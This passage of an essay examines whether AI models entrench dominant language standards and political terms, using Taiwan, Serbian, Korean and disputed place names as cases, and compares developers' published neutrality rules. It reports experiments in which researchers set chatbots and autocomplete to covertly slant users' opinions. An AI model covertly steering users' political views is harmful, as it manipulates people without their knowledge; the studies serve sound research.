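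*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes a test of the weak form. Sixty Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a holiday, and then drafted an email asking for leave. About half of them saw autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the favourite food and Christmas for the holiday, although the researchers had not told it to sound American.

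The suggestions made Indian and American writers harder to tell apart. A classifier trained on unassisted texts identified the writer's country 90.6% of the time, compared with 83.5% for one trained on assisted texts. For the emails, which don't mention dishes or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, and guessing would be right about half the time. Assisted Indian writing also came closer to unassisted American writing than assisted American writing came to unassisted Indian writing, though both effects were small. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups.

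On average, the model supplied about half the characters in the assisted Indian texts, so much of the convergence is in text the model wrote. Participants were not asked to write again without help, so the study doesn't show whether their own writing changed. The model may still entrench one side's norms in public text. An office worker in Taipei who accepts 視頻 in a press release has published that word, even if they use a different one in conversation.

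The strong form has better support than one might expect. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms for each thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The researchers assigned the words at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference.

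影片 and 視頻 are also two words for the same thing, so the same mechanism could work on them. But three minutes is short, and people don't associate "mug" with a foreign government. A Taiwanese player who recognised 視頻 as a mainland word might avoid it on purpose.

Yakura and colleagues looked for an effect outside the laboratory by counting words in 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be unscripted. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They estimated ChatGPT's effect from any gap that opened afterwards. "Delve", the best-known of these words, rose to about 44% above its comparison in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers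 repeated the analysis with 28 earlier, false release dates, they found no such rise.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar but weaker pattern in 22 million words from 17 podcasts. After 2022, 14 of their 20 target words became more common and six, including "crucial" and "realm", became rarer. The target words' synonyms split almost evenly between rises and falls. The researchers left open whether ChatGPT was the cause.

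The use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, ending about 15% below the comparison in science and technology podcasts. The fall began when OpenAI made a newer model free to use and people were starting to treat the word as a sign of machine-written text. If the new model caused the fall, a borrowed word lasts only as long as models keep supplying it. If embarrassment caused it, people drop a borrowed word once they notice where it comes from, and Taiwan's "China-language police" already point out mainland words to others. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less ridicule, have stayed more common. This suggests that the mainland forms most likely to last in Taiwan are ones that few people recognise as mainland forms, so a turn of phrase or a way of ordering a sentence is more likely to last than a word like 視頻 ("video").

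Suspicion of words associated with AI can also hurt people who already used them. In April 2024, the American investor Paul Graham wrote that "delve" in an email was a sign of ChatGPT, and many Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school. In *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, Ugwuanyi (2026) checked the popular theory that ChatGPT got the word from Nigerian workers who rated its answers. In a large collection of online news, "delve into" is most frequent in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and Nigeria is not near the top. A community can therefore lose standing because people believe, even wrongly, that a model writes like its members.

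All these measurements are of English words that aren't associated with any political side. They show that models can change what people say, but not whether models can move people from one standard to another, which people would probably resist more.

### Does a slanted model change what people believe?

To show that a slanted model changes beliefs, researchers have to compare people who used it with people who used an unslanted one. The comparison is convincing only if people used the models as they normally would and the difference lasted. Most experiments make this comparison, but they neither reproduce normal use nor show that the difference lasts.

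Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran the earliest experiment of this kind with a writing assistant, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to favour one answer. The assistant shifted the opinions people expressed in their posts, according to independent judges, and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

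More recent work by a team including Mor Naaman, one of the same researchers, covered subjects closer to party politics, such as the death penalty and votes for people with felony convictions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw slanted suggestions moved almost half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale. This group included people who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading them was enough. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did not protect people from this effect.

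*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested models instructed to argue for a given position on British political issues. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift in opinion. The model was about 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a single written message. A disputed name in an otherwise ordinary answer is more like the written message, but weaker, because it comes without an argument.

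In all these experiments, the researchers chose the subject and made people think about it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) avoided this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In the first, the chatbot covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. In the second, the chatbot was unmodified. In the third, people used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

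| Condition | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert slant | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of two months of hidden slant. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, since people in ordinary life don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument.

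Their result seems hard to reconcile with the autocomplete experiments, where a covert slant shifted views within minutes. The difference is probably due to exposure. Someone writing an essay on the death penalty encounters the slant while forming a view, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails may hardly ever mention economic policy. If so, the average of 1 point could hide larger shifts among the few people who discuss the subject often. A student in Taipei who has a model draft an essay on cross-Strait relations is in the same position as the essay writers.

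The covert experiment also differs from a model's default in strength and duration. The chatbot argued against each person's own view, which is more aggressive than calling a president a "leader" and so might have a larger effect. But it did so for only eight weeks, and people will encounter a model's default for years. Nobody knows whether a second eight weeks would add another point or nothing. The experiment is the best evidence so far on covert slant in everyday use, and it gives little reason to think such a slant changes many minds within a few months.

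Experience outside experiments fits that conclusion. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that the strongest models now out-argue champion debaters and professional canvassers, but points out that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion on that scale in real politics. This lack of evidence counts more against deliberate campaigns, which someone would probably notice, than against a slow drift that nobody intended.

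### Leaving the choice to the model

A model can determine which side's terms appear in print without persuading anyone. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At several points there were two defensible ways to proceed, and a coin toss had decided which one the agent would favour. The specialists went with the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Asked later to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

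None of this concerned language, and the agent argued openly for each option, so some of the specialists may really have been convinced. Still, choosing between two defensible options resembles choosing between 中國 ("China") and 大陸 ("the mainland") in a company report. A busy employee with no strong feelings about it will probably leave whichever word the model wrote, much as some Norwegian pupils took whichever schoolbooks they were handed. The obstacle that Velez and colleagues found doesn't apply here, because the published text can change without the reader's opinion changing.

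### What happens when models learn from models?

The third claim is that later models favour the larger standard more strongly because they are trained on earlier models' text. A model writes in the larger standard, people publish the result, and developers collect it to train the next model. Testing this directly would mean comparing a model trained on such text with an otherwise identical model trained without it. No one appears to have published such a test for two standards of one language.

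There is evidence for one step in this process. In the news collection that Ugwuanyi searched, "delve into" occurred between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words each year from 2018 to 2022, then 4.68 times in 2023 and 4.38 times in 2024. News sites are a common source of training text, so at least some of ChatGPT's writing habits have probably reached the text that newer models are trained on.

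A small calculation helps to show what the rest of the chain would require. It is an illustration with invented starting figures and not a forecast. Let *p* be the larger variety's share of the text in circulation, *s* the share of new text that models write, and *f*(*p*) the larger variety's share of what models write after learning from that text. In the next round, the larger variety's share is

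*p*′ = (1 − *s*)*p* + *s* · *f*(*p*).

Suppose that *p* is 70% and *s* is 30%. If models reproduce the mixture they learned from, *f*(*p*) = *p*, and the share stays at 70% however much they write. Now suppose that they exaggerate the majority according to

*f*(*p*) = *p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

If *p* is 70%, models would write the larger variety 84.5% of the time. Its overall share would rise to 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 84.5% = 74.3%, and then to 78.8% in the following round.

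The squared formula matches one way that software can choose words in practice. A common setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours likely words when it draws the next one from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it draws words in proportion to their probabilities, and at one half, it follows the squared formula exactly. If it always took the most likely word, a 70% majority would become 100% of the output.

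Subtracting *p* from both sides of the first equation gives *p*′ − *p* = *s*(*f*(*p*) − *p*). The larger variety therefore gains only if models overrepresent it relative to the text they learned from. If they reproduce it in the same proportion, its share stays the same however much text they write. Otherwise, the amount of text affects only how fast the share changes.

The equation also assumes, in its first term, that human writers drift with the text around them, so their own share rises from 70% to 74.3% after one round. If they keep to the standard they learned at school, that term stays at 0.7 × 70%, and the result is very different. The table compares these cases with one in which models write half their text in each variety.

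| Assumption | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models exaggerate the majority, and people drift with the text | 70% | 74.3% | 78.8% | 90.3% |
| Models exaggerate the majority, and people keep their own standard | 70% | 74.3% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| Models reproduce the mixture | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Models write half in each, and people drift with the text | 70% | 64% | 59.8% | 53.4% |

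The smaller variety eventually disappears in the first row, but in the second it loses about six points and then holds steady. So the feedback loop is dangerous mainly in combination with the first claim, that people adopt models' usage. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy and then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they changed their own about a third of the time. People may follow a model less readily on spelling, because most adults are sure of their spelling and the faces were hard to read.

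Researchers would have to measure *f* to find out which row is closest to reality. A developer could train the same small model several times, on text in which the larger standard makes up 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and count how often each copy writes in that standard. The results would show the shape of the curve before any post-training. For products in use, researchers would also need to know which variety users ask for, how much users correct before publishing, and how much machine-written text developers filter out before the next round of training. Companies hold most of that information.

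The limited evidence is mixed. ChatGPT's early overuse of "delve" shows that models can greatly amplify a form, but Yakura and colleagues found a much weaker preference for the word in GPT-5. Some newer models also write more balanced Portuguese than their predecessors, which would put *f* below *p*. Each release can change the curve, so *f* is unlikely to stay the same for five rounds.

For Chinese, it is also unclear which share should count as *p*. If a model treated traditional characters as a reliable sign of Taiwan, mainland pages would matter little, and *p* would be the proportion of mainland words within traditional text. Lyu and colleagues' results show that models only partly separate mainland from Taiwanese usage. Each mainland word that a Taiwanese user publishes also makes traditional text a slightly less reliable guide to Taiwanese usage for the next model.

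### Taiwan: lost usage or cheaper writing?

In Taiwan, the argument extends beyond vocabulary to identity and culture. The International Affairs Review's *Is AI Quietly Undermining Taiwanese Identity?* warns that the spread of chatbots may weaken a key marker of Taiwanese identity. The technology executive Hsiao Hsin-cheng said on 4 December that AI full of content from outside Taiwan could speed the decline of local culture, and called this more frightening than Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok (Epoch Times Taiwan, 2026, *AI衝擊文化 台灣擴充主權語料庫* ["AI hits culture, Taiwan expands its sovereign corpus"]).

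The fear that models entrench one side rests partly on a large imbalance in their training text. In an interview in Newtalk's *讓AI讀書算犯法？* (2026) ("Is it a crime to let AI read?"), the Taiwanese artist Wu Che-yu estimates that traditional characters make up less than 1% of the Chinese text that mainstream models learn from, and nobody disputes that they are the smaller share. He worries that users everywhere, including Taiwanese users, will adopt China's perspective without realising it.

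Yet models could also help a smaller standard. If they can produce correct prose in Taiwan's Chinese on request, that standard needs fewer writers to keep up with a larger one. Wu's own project is the best example. Taiwan.md, an open website that he started and volunteers maintain, uses AI tools every day to collect material and edit it into articles in Taiwan's Chinese, mainly for language models to read. By October 2026 it had 1,123 articles, far more than a small group of volunteers could easily have written by hand.

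Ugwuanyi discusses what the linguist Christian Mair calls the "standardisation paradox" in English. AI may make English more uniform by favouring standard forms, but it may also make it more varied because models learn from Englishes around the world.

Easier writing increases the smaller standard's share only if its users gain more than the larger standard's users do. They might, where cost was the obstacle. A software company that would never pay to translate its menus for a few hundred thousand Nynorsk users may do it if a model does most of the translating. But in the experiment with Indian and American writers, the Indians didn't clearly gain more. Suggestions in a style not made for them cut their writing time by 35%, compared with 30% for the Americans, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The Indians accepted more suggestions, but they had to alter them in more of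 their texts and gained less speed from each one.

Quality matters even more when the text is meant for training. If the AI tools used to produce a site like Taiwan.md leave mainland phrases in its articles, models later trained on those articles will learn the phrases as Taiwanese. A thousand checked articles could therefore do more for Taiwanese usage than a million unchecked ones.

Taiwan's government is also collecting text. Its "sovereign" training corpus has grown about tenfold in nearly a year, to 6.5 billion tokens, and the deputy digital minister Hou Yi-hsiu called it the basis for Taiwan's existence in the world of AI. Only about 1% of the material comes from private sources, according to Newtalk, and copyright law is one reason. In July 2025 a doctoral student at National Taiwan University faced a criminal complaint from the Central News Agency because traditional Chinese text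 the student had shared for training included 140,000 of the agency's articles. The two sides settled. The agency was protecting its property, but such cases keep carefully edited Taiwanese prose out of the training data, while much of the mainland's state-scripted news circulates freely.

No published study appears to have followed a politically divided language community over time to see whether AI use changes its members' words or opinions. Norway counts its Nynorsk pupils every year, but those figures don't include who uses which model. In Taiwan, reports of young people saying 視頻, the mainland word for "video", point to Chinese video apps, which have been spreading mainland words at the same time as chatbots.

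Researchers could adapt the method that Yakura and colleagues used on podcasts. They could count pairs such as 影片 and 視頻 each month in unscripted Taiwanese recordings, and ask the same panel of people each year which models and video apps they use. If heavy AI users moved towards mainland words faster than other people who watch the same videos, that would be the first real sign of entrenchment. The start date would be harder to determine than for English, because ChatGPT's early vocabulary was unusually distinctive and Taiwanese users now have many models to choose from. But podcasts from before November 2022 are still online, so researchers could measure a baseline.

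## What rule should a model follow, and who should set it?

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argued, against liberals who hoped otherwise, that governments cannot stay out of culture the way they can stay out of religion. A state doesn't need an official religion, but its parliaments, courts and schools all have to work in some language. People who grew up speaking that language gain an advantage, so a government that claims to leave culture alone has already favoured them.

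The argument also holds for the form of a model's writing, since a model has to spell each word in some way. But a government chooses one language, or a few, for everybody because teachers, judges and printed forms cost money. A model can write Taiwanese Mandarin for one user and Putonghua for the next at almost no extra cost. Its developer still has to choose a default for users who have given no clue about what they prefer.

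Kymlicka's argument is also about which language public business is conducted in, not what people say in it. A schoolbook can explain what Catholics believe about the Pope without endorsing it, and a model can similarly write that Beijing claims Taiwan as a province and that Taiwan's government rejects the claim. Attributing a contested claim, or giving both versions, is much closer to the separation of church and state than any choice of spelling can be.

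Even if a model attributes contested claims, someone has to decide which claims count as contested. International courts have ruled that the Srebrenica massacre was genocide, so an answer that presented this as merely the Bosniak view would mislead people. Attributing a claim also requires naming the parties, and Beijing's style guide prohibits even the phrase "Taiwan's government".

The political theorist Stilz contrasts two positions on what a state may do when it has to choose between languages. Civic nationalists think a state may sometimes promote a language, as long as it isn't trying to favour a culture. Liberal culturalists, including Kymlicka, think a state must promote the languages of its historic nations, and should do so partly to support their cultures. A company that defaults to American English because most of its customers use it could appeal to the first position, but a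 government that builds a model to protect the national culture needs the second.

The essay *Language Rights* (2020) defends "neutrality as equal respect", the idea that state acts shouldn't disadvantage people because of their identities. Applied to a model, this would make the default spelling less important than how the model treats people who write or speak differently. A British user who gets "color" loses little, because one instruction can change it, but a job applicant loses a good deal if a model recommends them for farm work because of their Bavarian dialect.

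### Six rules and five hard cases

A developer could tell a model to match the user's variety of the language, follow the majority, follow the law where the user is, use an international body's term, give both terms, or ask the user. Five cases show where each rule fails.

- Someone asks in traditional characters whether Taiwan is a country.
- A user in Sarajevo writes *Gdje mogu kupiti mlijeko?* ("Where can I buy milk?"), which is correct in Bosnian, Croatian and Montenegrin, and in the Serbian that Bosnian Serbs speak.
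- A Korean text has to name both Korean states. South Koreans call the North 북한 (*Bukhan*), "north Han", after their own country's name, *Hanguk*. The North long called the South 남조선 (*Namjosŏn*), "south Chosŏn", after its own.
- A text mentions the city in Northern Ireland that Irish nationalists call Derry and many unionists call Londonderry, its legal name in the United Kingdom.
- A text mentions the body of water that President Trump renamed the Gulf of America in January 2025, and that Mexico and most other countries still call the Gulf of Mexico.

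| Rule | Taiwan | Sarajevo | The two Koreas | Derry | The Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the user's variety | Settles the script, not the status | Several standards fit | Each side's own terms | Only if the user has named the city | Only if the user has named it |
| Follow the majority | Mainland terms | Serbian | Southern terms | Depends on whose majority | Gulf of Mexico |
| Follow the law where the user is | Opposite answers in Taipei and Beijing | Three official languages | Opposite answers | Londonderry in the UK | Gulf of America in the US |
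| Use an international term | "Taiwan, Province of China" at the UN | Separate codes, no choice | Both formal names | Usually the UK's name | Gulf of Mexico |
| Give both terms | Suits claims | Unreadable in running text | Works at first mention | Works at first mention | Works at first mention |
| Ask | Seldom needed | Can amount to asking about ethnicity | Useful for documents | Can amount to asking about religion | Seldom needed |

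Matching the user is the best rule for script and everyday words. Traditional characters are a good reason to answer in the same script, but not to change the answer about sovereignty, since the writer may live in Taipei, Hong Kong or San Francisco, and supporters of both main parties in Taiwan use them. For the question about milk, a model can use words that all the standards share until it needs one that differs, such as "train", which is *vlak* in Croatian and *voz* in Bosnian and Serbian. If a user has written "Derry", repeating it is polite, while replying with "Londonderry" would look like a correction.

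When its developer sets no rule, a model roughly follows the majority, which protects smaller groups least. Following the majority also requires deciding which population to count. Derry has a nationalist majority, but the majority might differ in Northern Ireland or the United Kingdom as a whole.

### Whose law, and where?

Google Maps is the best-known example of following the law where the user is. NPR reports that Google shows people the name that is official in their own country, and shows both names to everyone else when countries disagree. It switched American users to "Gulf of America" on 10 February 2025, after the US government changed its register of place names. Google's *How GNIS' Lake Ontario/Lake America name change in the U.S. will appear* (2026) explains that, under the same policy, people in the United States will see "Lake America", people in Canada will see "Lake Ontario",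 and people elsewhere will see both.

Google follows the law of the country where the reader is. This rule is predictable and means Google needs no opinion of its own about the Gulf, but it didn't keep the company out of the dispute. According to Fortune, Mexico first asked Google not to put the new name on Mexican territorial waters and then sued. Mexico was appealing to the law that governs the water, wherever the reader is.

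The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, also considers where a place is. Poynter (2025) explains that AP accepted Trump's renaming of an Alaskan mountain, from Denali to Mount McKinley, because the mountain "lies solely in the United States". AP kept "Gulf of Mexico" because it writes for a global audience and the name is centuries old. Following the law of the place works for a mountain inside one country, but it can't settle what to call Taiwan, because the dispute is about whose territory Taiwan is. The same problem arises in Korea, because South Korea's constitution claims the whole peninsula.

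A model's situation is closer to AP's than to that of Google Maps. A map label stays on one person's screen, but a paragraph that a model writes in Houston may end up in a report for readers in Veracruz. AP needs a single wording for all its readers, and it recommends using the historic name while acknowledging Trump's (Michigan Public, 2025). The White House responded by blocking an AP reporter from two official events. A developer that sells to governments could face similar pressure over the name its model uses.

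### International terms, double names and questions

An international body's terms work best when both sides belong to it. Both Koreas joined the United Nations in 1991, and it uses the formal name each chose for itself. But Beijing has held China's seat since 1971, and the UN writes "Taiwan, Province of China". The Olympic movement uses "Chinese Taipei", a compromise that people in Taiwan seldom use for their own country. So this rule is least helpful to a side that other states have kept out. For the Sarajevo case, the international language codes have a label for each standard and one for the whole group, so they don't settle which to use.

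A model that gives both terms to be fair must still choose which comes first. Outside the United States and Mexico, Google's label reads "Gulf of Mexico (Gulf of America)". The oil company Hess reverses the order and adds that it "previously presented" the water as the Gulf of Mexico, which makes the older name sound obsolete, according to Bloomberg Government's *America or Mexico?*. Alphabetical order would at least be unrelated to the dispute, and would put America before Mexico and Derry before Londonderry. Readers can easily take in two names for a city once in an article, but would probably find both words for "bread" tiresome throughout a recipe.

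Some writers avoid the disputed name. According to Bloomberg Government, Exxon Mobil now writes "the Gulf", and Southwest Airlines stopped naming the Gulf in its annual report after doing so for years. Korean negotiators have long said 남측 ("the south side") and 북측 ("the north side"). Avoiding the name works in conversation, but a contract or a search query usually needs the full name.

Calling a side by its own name for itself can be hostile. Since Kim Jong Un renounced reunification at the end of 2023, North Korean media have mostly called the South 한국 (*Hanguk*), as South Koreans do, but to mark it as a foreign and hostile country. A model that followed the rule of using the name each side prefers would use the same word.

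Asking the user would solve many of these cases, but it interrupts people and can intrude. A user in Sarajevo who has to pick Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian is in effect stating an ethnicity. Asking who will read the text is better, since a letter to a Croatian-language school needs Croatian whoever writes it. A model working unattended can choose a name and mention the choice when it delivers the work.

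The cases suggest an order of precedence more than a single rule. A model can follow explicit instructions first, then the user's own words, then the needs of the intended readers, and use a general default only when it has none of these. None of them is a good reason to change a factual answer.

### Can form follow the user while facts stay constant?

OpenAI commits to this idea in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which says that localisation, meaning the adaptation of a model to a country, may change language and tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, the answer must state what kind of information is missing and why, and it must also identify anything added.

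Models don't yet meet this standard across languages. For *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 19,712 responses, in English and Mandarin, to statements about tensions between the United States and China. They paired each statement with a version that swapped the two countries, so that a general tendency to agree would cancel out. All eleven models leaned more towards China in Mandarin. The language of the question mattered about as much as the developer's home country, and the two effects added together. Chupilkin's results on the war in Ukraine also changed with the language.

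A more basic objection is that some word choices are also political claims. In Serbian, the official name for Kosovo is *Kosovo i Metohija*. A Serbian civil servant may regard it as simply the correct term, but many Kosovo Albanians regard it as a claim on their country. *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages* (Antonijević Ubois, 2026), a paper about bias in language technology, uses "Kosovo and Metohija" in its English text, with a footnote about the territory's 2008 declaration of independence. Taiwan has a similar dispute over the fifty years before 1945, which some call 日治 ("Japanese rule") and others 日據 ("Japanese occupation"). The second term implies that Japan had no right to be there.

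The rule can still work despite this objection if it applies to the information in an answer and not to every word. Before comparing answers about Taiwan, a tester could list the facts any good answer must include: Taiwan elects its own government, the People's Republic has never governed it, Beijing claims it, and few states formally recognise it. Answers in simplified and traditional characters could then use different names and still pass, as long as both include these facts. A name that itself implies a claim, such as *Kosovo i Metohija*, would need a short explanation like the one in the footnote.

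This test works better for omissions than for emphasis. Two histories of Derry could contain the same facts and still leave readers with opposite sympathies, because one opens with the siege of 1689 and the other with the British army's killings on Bloody Sunday in 1972. "Balance of facts" is therefore harder to check than "substance". "Constant" has to mean that the same question about the same place gets the same answer, not that everyone gets an identical answer, since a Canadian who asks about parental leave needs Canadian rules.

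### What three developers have published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish rules for how their models should handle politics. The table compares provisions from the January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, and Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app*.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded terms | "adopt neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology where possible" | "avoid subjective terms unless quoting directly or citing specific sources" | No provision |
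| Divisive topics | Several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus" | Attention in proportion to "acceptance and evidential support" | "a balanced presentation of multiple points of view" |
| Language and place | By default, reply in the user's language, not that of the business running the service | Localisation may not override the rule on objectivity, except to comply with the law | No provision |
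| Who can change the default | Businesses, for example to run debate practice | Users and developers | Users, by asking for a perspective |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's provisions on loaded terms would apply differently to the hard cases. "Londonderry" isn't subjective in the way that "brutal" or "heroic" is, so OpenAI's wording barely covers it. Anthropic's wording does cover it, but "where possible" leaves open what to do when neither name is neutral, which is the situation Kymlicka described.

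OpenAI's provision on attention raises the question of whose acceptance counts. Most governments accept some version of Beijing's "one China" position or avoid contradicting it, while most people in Taiwan don't want Beijing to govern them. Counting states, residents or specialists would each give a different level of acceptance. Evidence can settle who governs Taiwan now, but it can't settle who ought to govern it.

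Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* covers six kinds of harmful output, including threats to children and sexually explicit material. Neither this list nor Google's general approach deals with disputed names or varieties of a language. Google has the most precise naming rule for its maps but has published no comparable rule for its chatbot.

No provision in the table covers the choice between two standards of one language. Anthropic's default of replying in the user's language comes closest, but it leaves open which standard of Chinese or Portuguese to use. A sentence about this would be easy to add and, unlike a rule on Taiwan's status, would offend almost nobody.

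The companies also give businesses that build on their models more freedom than they allow in their own products. OpenAI lets a developer make a model argue from one point of view, and gives the example of an app that opposes affirmative action. Third parties that customise ChatGPT itself must not introduce biases that would keep people from forming informed opinions. A newspaper in Taipei and a publisher that follows Beijing's style could therefore both build products on the same model, each with its own vocabulary. Readers might not know that either had changed the default.

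OpenAI's promise to flag legal changes also has a gap, because it covers information that a law makes OpenAI leave out or add but doesn't mention replaced names. If a law required "Lake America", the answer wouldn't leave out any information about the lake, and a user might never learn that Canadians were reading another name.

### Do the companies test their rules abroad?

A published rule is only useful if someone checks whether the model follows it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes one way to check. Testers give a model two requests on the same issue from opposing sides, such as one for an essay praising the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay praising the Republicans'. A second model judges whether the two replies have similar depth and evidence. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Even-handedness scores ranged from 66% for Meta's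 Llama 4 to 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's own two models scored 94% and 95%.

Anthropic used its own model as the main judge, but a check with OpenAI's GPT-5 as judge gave similar results. A bigger limitation is that the questions mainly concerned American politics, and the company states that it did not assess international contexts. A high score is therefore not evidence that a model treats Taipei and Beijing, or Zagreb and Belgrade, evenly. Testers could easily adapt the method by asking for the best case for each side's position on Taiwan, first in simplified and then in traditional characters, and comparing all four replies.

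The Decoder argues in *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* that Anthropic is bringing Claude into line with current political demands in the United States. It cites a trait the company trains into Claude, respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions", but the full sentence also mentions progressive viewpoints. Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, before the current administration took office, though it also revises them regularly. The Decoder's evidence doesn't show that the US government dictated the rule, but it does show how American the idea of balance is, since a midpoint between Republicans and Democrats is of little use to a reader in Sarajevo.

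### Who should set the rule?

Developers set these rules now. When they publish them, someone in Derry can read the rules and object to them, but has no vote on them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a public framework and says more people should be able to help shape AI. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, says Anthropic's constitution for Claude contributes meaningfully to transparency in a field where secrecy is normal. But he also notes that it generally places Anthropic's interests above those of users and the businesses Anthropic serves.

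Governments have a better claim to speak for a public, but when speakers of a language are politically divided, each government speaks for one side. The American register of place names is a neutral technical source for most rivers and hills, but a president changed its entry for the Gulf with one order. A developer that automatically copies official registers in effect lets each government control the names its citizens read.

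Language councils and dictionary makers are a better authority on form because they already record what is correct in each standard. A developer that follows Taipei's dictionaries for Taiwanese users and Beijing's for mainland users offends neither government. But these bodies can't settle disputed names, and Norway's failed attempt to merge its two written standards shows that even a parliament can't make people accept forms they dislike.

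For disputed names, developers could do what AP does and publish each decision with a reason. A list covering Derry, the Gulf and the Korean states would let people on both sides check whether the company applies the same reasoning to all of them. Anyone who believes that a place's residents should decide its name would have to accept the result in Taiwan as well as in Crimea. Companies may prefer to keep their choices vague because such a list would attract lobbying, but the choices already show in the model's output.

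### Should each country build its own model?

Governments that don't trust foreign companies to choose well can pay for a model of their own. Taiwan is speeding up work on local models to counter the mainland content in other models' training data and to protect its language and culture, according to a July report by TechNews (2026) based on Nikkei Asia. Portugal's government finances AMALIA. The Serbian government's technology office announced in 2026 that it would develop a large language model for Serbian with some of the researchers who had long asked for one.

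Antonijević Ubois interviewed ten of Serbia's specialists in 2025, before that announcement. A mathematician recalled that reviewers had rejected an earlier proposal for language tools, saying that Serbian is small and "everyone works in English". Others argued that a model trained mostly on English reproduces Serbian only roughly, without its history or nuance. One had asked a commercial model for jokes about Serbs and got many offensive ones. The specialists also wanted a model for public offices that runs on computers in Serbia, so that citizens' data doesn't leave the country.

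These specialists work in the field that would receive the money, so they would be expected to support it. The evidence that native models perform better is also dated. Antonijević Ubois relies partly on a study from 2019, when language models were much smaller than they are now. Google's general model already writes European Portuguese more reliably than AMALIA when asked to use it, so the best case for a national model now depends more on the variety it uses by default and who controls it than on the quality of its prose.

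Local development doesn't guarantee local norms either. Serbia's state-funded Institute for Artificial Intelligence trained a model on OpenAI material it had machine-translated into Serbian, according to a specialist Antonijević Ubois interviewed. The model then produced invented words such as *аффекција*, from the English "affection". The largest Serbian collection on a popular site for sharing AI data has about 23 billion words, but only 7 to 9 billion are Serbian. The rest come from other South Slavic languages. In Taiwan, the locally developed TAIDE model gave answers that matched Beijing's position on nearly half of Lin and Fan's statements in simplified characters.

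If a national model succeeds, it will reflect its sponsor's norms. One of the Serbian specialists called for a "dataset of national importance" covering everything that represents Serbian culture, but someone has to decide what belongs in it. When another specialist pressed for more women authors in a training collection, some colleagues put budget and computing limits first. In Taiwan, a government model has to choose between 中國 ("China") and 大陸 ("the mainland"), and the preferred word could change after an election. A foreign company's model at least doesn't depend on which party is in power in Taipei.

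A state's borders also don't match where the speakers of its language live. Serbian has official status in Serbia, Bosnia, Montenegro and Kosovo, and minority status in Croatia and several other countries. Bosnian Serbs call their language Serbian but say *mlijeko*, not *mleko*, so a model built around Belgrade's usage could default to the wrong form for them. Brazilians are Portugal's largest immigrant group, and AMALIA tends to keep European features even when asked for Brazilian Portuguese. Angolans and Mozambicans, who learn a standard close to Portugal's at school, had no say in AMALIA's vocabulary.

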